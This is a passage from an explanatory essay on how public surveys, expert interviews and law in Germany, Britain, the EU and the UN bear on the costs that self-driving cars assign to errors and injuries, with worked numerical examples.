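Nobody has shown whether the survey's matrices would satisfy rule 9. They reduced the number of overlooked people, but their effect on injuries has not been measured, and that count would have to include injuries from additional braking. If sudden stops hurt more passengers, total injuries could still fall, but not everyone would benefit equally.

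#### A cost by age

Setting a higher cost for a child's death, as in the Swedish survey, conflicts with rule 9 no matter how many people support the higher cost. Awad and colleagues cite this as a clear disagreement between the public and the commission. Public support for favouring the young is less settled than it may seem, because it depends heavily on whether the question offers equal treatment as an option.

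Removing age from the costs doesn't remove it from the decision, because age also affects how likely someone is to survive. Suppose a car must hit either a child, who would have a 20% chance of dying, or an elderly person, who would have a 40% chance (both figures are invented). If each death has a cost of 1, the expected costs are 0.2 and 0.4, so the car hits the child. To ignore age completely, the car would have to use the same probability of death for both. The ban on distinctions by physical constitution suggests that the commission would want this, but the car would then be using less accurate predictions than it could.

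Giving children more room in ordinary traffic is easier to defend. Children are more likely to run into the road, so there is a reason for the car to slow down that doesn't depend on valuing their lives more highly. This is harder to defend when the extra room brings the car closer to somebody else.

### The European approach to sharing risk

A European Commission expert group took up this problem in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, co-wrote the report. The group says that no category of road user should face more risk from self-driving cars than from conventional driving, and that developers should reduce existing differences in exposure to harm. It also permits cars to behave differently around vulnerable people, which, according to Chan and colleagues, is meant to correct these inequalities. The group expects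 acceptable behaviour in dilemmas to emerge from the same principles.

An example by Awad and colleagues shows what this means for costs. Conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Programs A and B each kill 20 people but divide the deaths differently between passengers and cyclists. Program C is an invented addition to their example.

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total | Fall in passenger deaths | Fall in cyclist deaths |
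|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 | – | – |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 | 81% | 75% |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 | 99% | 5% |
| Program C | 0 | 18 | 18 | 100% | 10% |

All three programs make both groups safer. If every death has the same cost, program C is best. But nearly all its benefits go to passengers, and only program A comes close to reducing everyone's risk equally.

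A higher cost for cyclists' deaths can change the result. If a passenger's death costs 1 and a cyclist's costs w, program A costs 15 + 5w and program C costs 18w. Program A has the lower cost when w is greater than 15/13, or about 1.15, so a modest extra weight for cyclists is enough to justify two more deaths in total for a fairer distribution. Neither group's rules settle whether the fairer distribution is worth the extra deaths. This is a value judgement, and researchers could usefully ask the public about it.

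The European group says that its principles can't work through a "mechanical top-down procedure" and calls for inclusive deliberation on such questions with affected groups and the wider public. A survey can be part of this, but deliberation also involves hearing other people's reasons and possibly changing one's mind, and the respondents who filled in the cost matrix did neither.

### The law in late 2026

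Germany put part of the commission's approach into law in 2021. Its Road Traffic Act now requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If the car must endanger one person or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics, which rules out survey-derived costs for age, gender or status.

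The act doesn't say whether the number of victims may count, and Paulo and colleagues still consider the regulation of dilemmas ambiguous. The prevailing view in German criminal law is that killing one person to save another is not justified, though the law may excuse people who kill to save their own lives. Paulo and colleagues argue that this doesn't settle how to program cars, because judges developed these principles for people in sudden emergencies, while a car's rules apply to many future crashes. They also suggest that a state's duty to protect life might require a car to save one group instead of letting both die.

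In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles. Under Principle 6, cars should minimise risk to their occupants and others while avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under Principle 7, people more at risk, including children, older adults and disabled people, should receive particular consideration. The consultation on the draft ran until 9 September 2026, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* by the law firm CMS.

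The draft doesn't assign costs to injuries or errors, and it allows different ones. In the example with cyclists, none of the three programs increases either group's risk compared with conventional cars, so principle 6 might allow all of them. That depends on whether regulators compare a program with human driving or with a safer alternative program.

The British government did ask the public about the general standard, in research by Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues that included six workshops in three locations. Participants gave the "careful and competent" standard moderate support, and more when they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver. They tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than statistics or outcomes. This suggests a problem for cost surveys, which ask people to give their judgement as a number.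 The government also decided against a numerical safety target, partly because there are too few self-driving cars in Britain to test such a target.

International rules will apply too. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation requires manufacturers to present evidence that their systems don't pose an unreasonable risk. The Department for Transport expects it to come into force in early 2027 and says it requires systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

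Public judgements could help determine which risks count as "unreasonable". Chan and colleagues quote a definition from automotive safety, under which a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". If regulators use this definition, a carmaker could cite a survey as evidence of what society accepts, without using the survey's numbers as costs in the car's decision rules.

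### How experts' views compare

If experts reached clear and consistent answers, there would be less need to ask the public. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 people who develop, test or regulate self-driving cars, or work in related fields. In one scenario, the car must hit one of two pedestrians after a blind bend. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car. The occupant dies if the car stays on course, and a pedestrian on the pavement dies if it swerves. The interviewers then changed details, such as the number of people or their ages, to see whether the experts changed their minds.

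Eight experts changed their answers in both scenarios and 13 in neither. Another eight changed their answer in only one, 11 wavered without committing themselves, and six avoided the question. The reasons they gave were also varied:

- Seventeen appealed to saving more lives. Some had a practical reason, namely that a group's movements are harder to predict, so the car should give it more room.
- Ten considered traffic rules especially important.
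- Ten referred to responsibility. Eight of them would not sacrifice the pedestrian on the pavement however the details changed, because the passengers had chosen to accept the risk of travelling.
- Five thought a person's character or value to society should count.
- Three would always protect the occupants.

The interviewers asked different follow-up questions, so these numbers show which reasons came up, not how many experts would accept each one. Still, the experts' reasons resemble the public's. In the similar Swedish dilemma with a fallen rock, about half the respondents always saved law-abiding adult pedestrians, however many passengers died. The experts who wanted to weigh people's character departed further from the German rules than most of the public does when equal treatment is an option.

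Many experts don't see themselves as the right people to decide. In an earlier article, *Bearing the weight*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024) report that experts feel responsible for how cars behave in collisions but don't feel ethically well equipped. The experts would welcome a clear and simple framework from government or industry.

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts about ordinary driving instead of fatal crashes. In their main example, a passenger is hurrying to a meeting and the car is behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines prohibit crossing into it. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the rule. They also considered efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. One pointed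 out that a car allowed to take no risk might not move at all.

Based on these interviews, Suryana and colleagues propose that cars may break a traffic rule when strict obedience would undermine more important values and the exception is properly justified. Some experts interviewed by Milford and colleagues gave less permissive answers about crashes. The proposal also differs from the British draft, which begins by requiring cars to follow traffic law. Experts agree that safety comes first, but this doesn't determine how much delay or rule-breaking a small increase in safety is worth, which a cost table must specify.

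### Combining public and expert judgement

Awad and colleagues propose a division of work they call "society in the loop". Engineers explain what the car can do, scholars of ethics and law propose how it should behave, and behavioural scientists measure what the public expects. Regulators then monitor the cars and use their powers to influence manufacturers. The process repeats as cars and opinions change.

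Reed Mobility's proposal for ethical goal functions involves the public earlier. Connected Automated Driving's *How to deliver safe, ethical, equitable road use with automated vehicles* describes the proposed process, in which communities deliberate about how cars should behave and regulators turn the results into a framework for developers. Reed Mobility tried part of this process with a survey of more than 2,000 people and two workshops. The aim was to identify "ethical red lines", according to the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, which publicised the research.

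A red line can forbid a car to consider gender, but the car still needs costs to weigh needless stops against missed pedestrians. Workshops are well suited to finding red lines and the reasons behind them, but they are too small to estimate 30 separate costs reliably. A large survey can estimate them, but it gives people little time to learn. It would make sense to use both, with a workshop examining how a car would behave under the survey's costs.

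Neither proposal specifies what should happen when informed members of the public and experts still disagree. Awad and colleagues leave the decision to policymakers. That is defensible if policymakers publish the costs they chose and their reasons, since otherwise nobody could tell whether public opinion had any effect.

### From survey answers to commercial cars

The paper by Chan and colleagues includes a comment by people in the car industry, who see public surveys as a possible way to learn what society expects of perception software. They say that software using the survey's costs detected more pedestrians at almost the same rate of false positives. This description is generous, because the software also falsely labelled many more pixels as human. Their main reservation is that safety depends on the whole system. The software that plans the car's path can make up for some perception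 errors, so engineers have to consider the rest of the car when they set the requirements for perception.

The costs that suit the camera software depend on the car's other sensors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose respondents imagine that the car relies on its camera alone, and rate overlooking a person as 30 times as bad as a false alarm. The software should then report a person when the probability that one is there exceeds about 3%. Now suppose the car also has lidar, which detects 95% of the people the camera misses, and brakes if either sensor reports someone. Only one in 20 of the camera's misses now puts a person in danger, while a false alarm still stops the car. The ratio falls from 30 to 1.5, and the threshold rises to 40%. The respondents' values haven't changed, but copying their original costs into the camera software would cause many unnecessary stops.

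The industry authors also suggest comparing the software with human perception, by asking what people see instead of what they expect a car to see. This would be easier to test, but it would make human eyesight the standard, and people overlook pedestrians too.

A self-driving car may have no table of costs to fill in. Reed Mobility's *Self-driving but guided by humans* (2023) explains that developers commonly use machine learning, in which a system learns to associate what it perceives with correct driving behaviour. The trade-offs are then spread throughout the trained network. Developers could still use survey answers to design training rewards or to check how the finished car behaves.

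Little is publicly known about the costs in commercial cars' decision rules. Milford and colleagues mention a 2014 Google patent for a car that positions itself within its lane to reduce its own risk, but a patent doesn't prove that any car works this way. They also cite 2016 reports that Mercedes-Benz would put its cars' occupants before other road users. After the reports drew criticism, the company denied having made such a decision. One expert interviewed by Milford and colleagues had heard from several companies that the occupants' survival came first, but this evidence is second-hand.

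Waymo did not explain the damage score mentioned in its recall report, but its safety statistics are more detailed. The Department for Transport cites Waymo research covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, which found that its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. Regulators can use such figures to check whether one group bears more of the risk, but not to work out the costs in the cars' decision rules, because better sensors or more cautious speeds could produce the same results.

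Neither Chan and colleagues nor Awad and colleagues report that a carmaker or regulator has adopted their survey's numbers. Chan and colleagues, who included employees of Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD, say that they neither recommend their matrices nor advise against them. The British government has used public research to help define good driving, but not to set the cost of an error or an injury.
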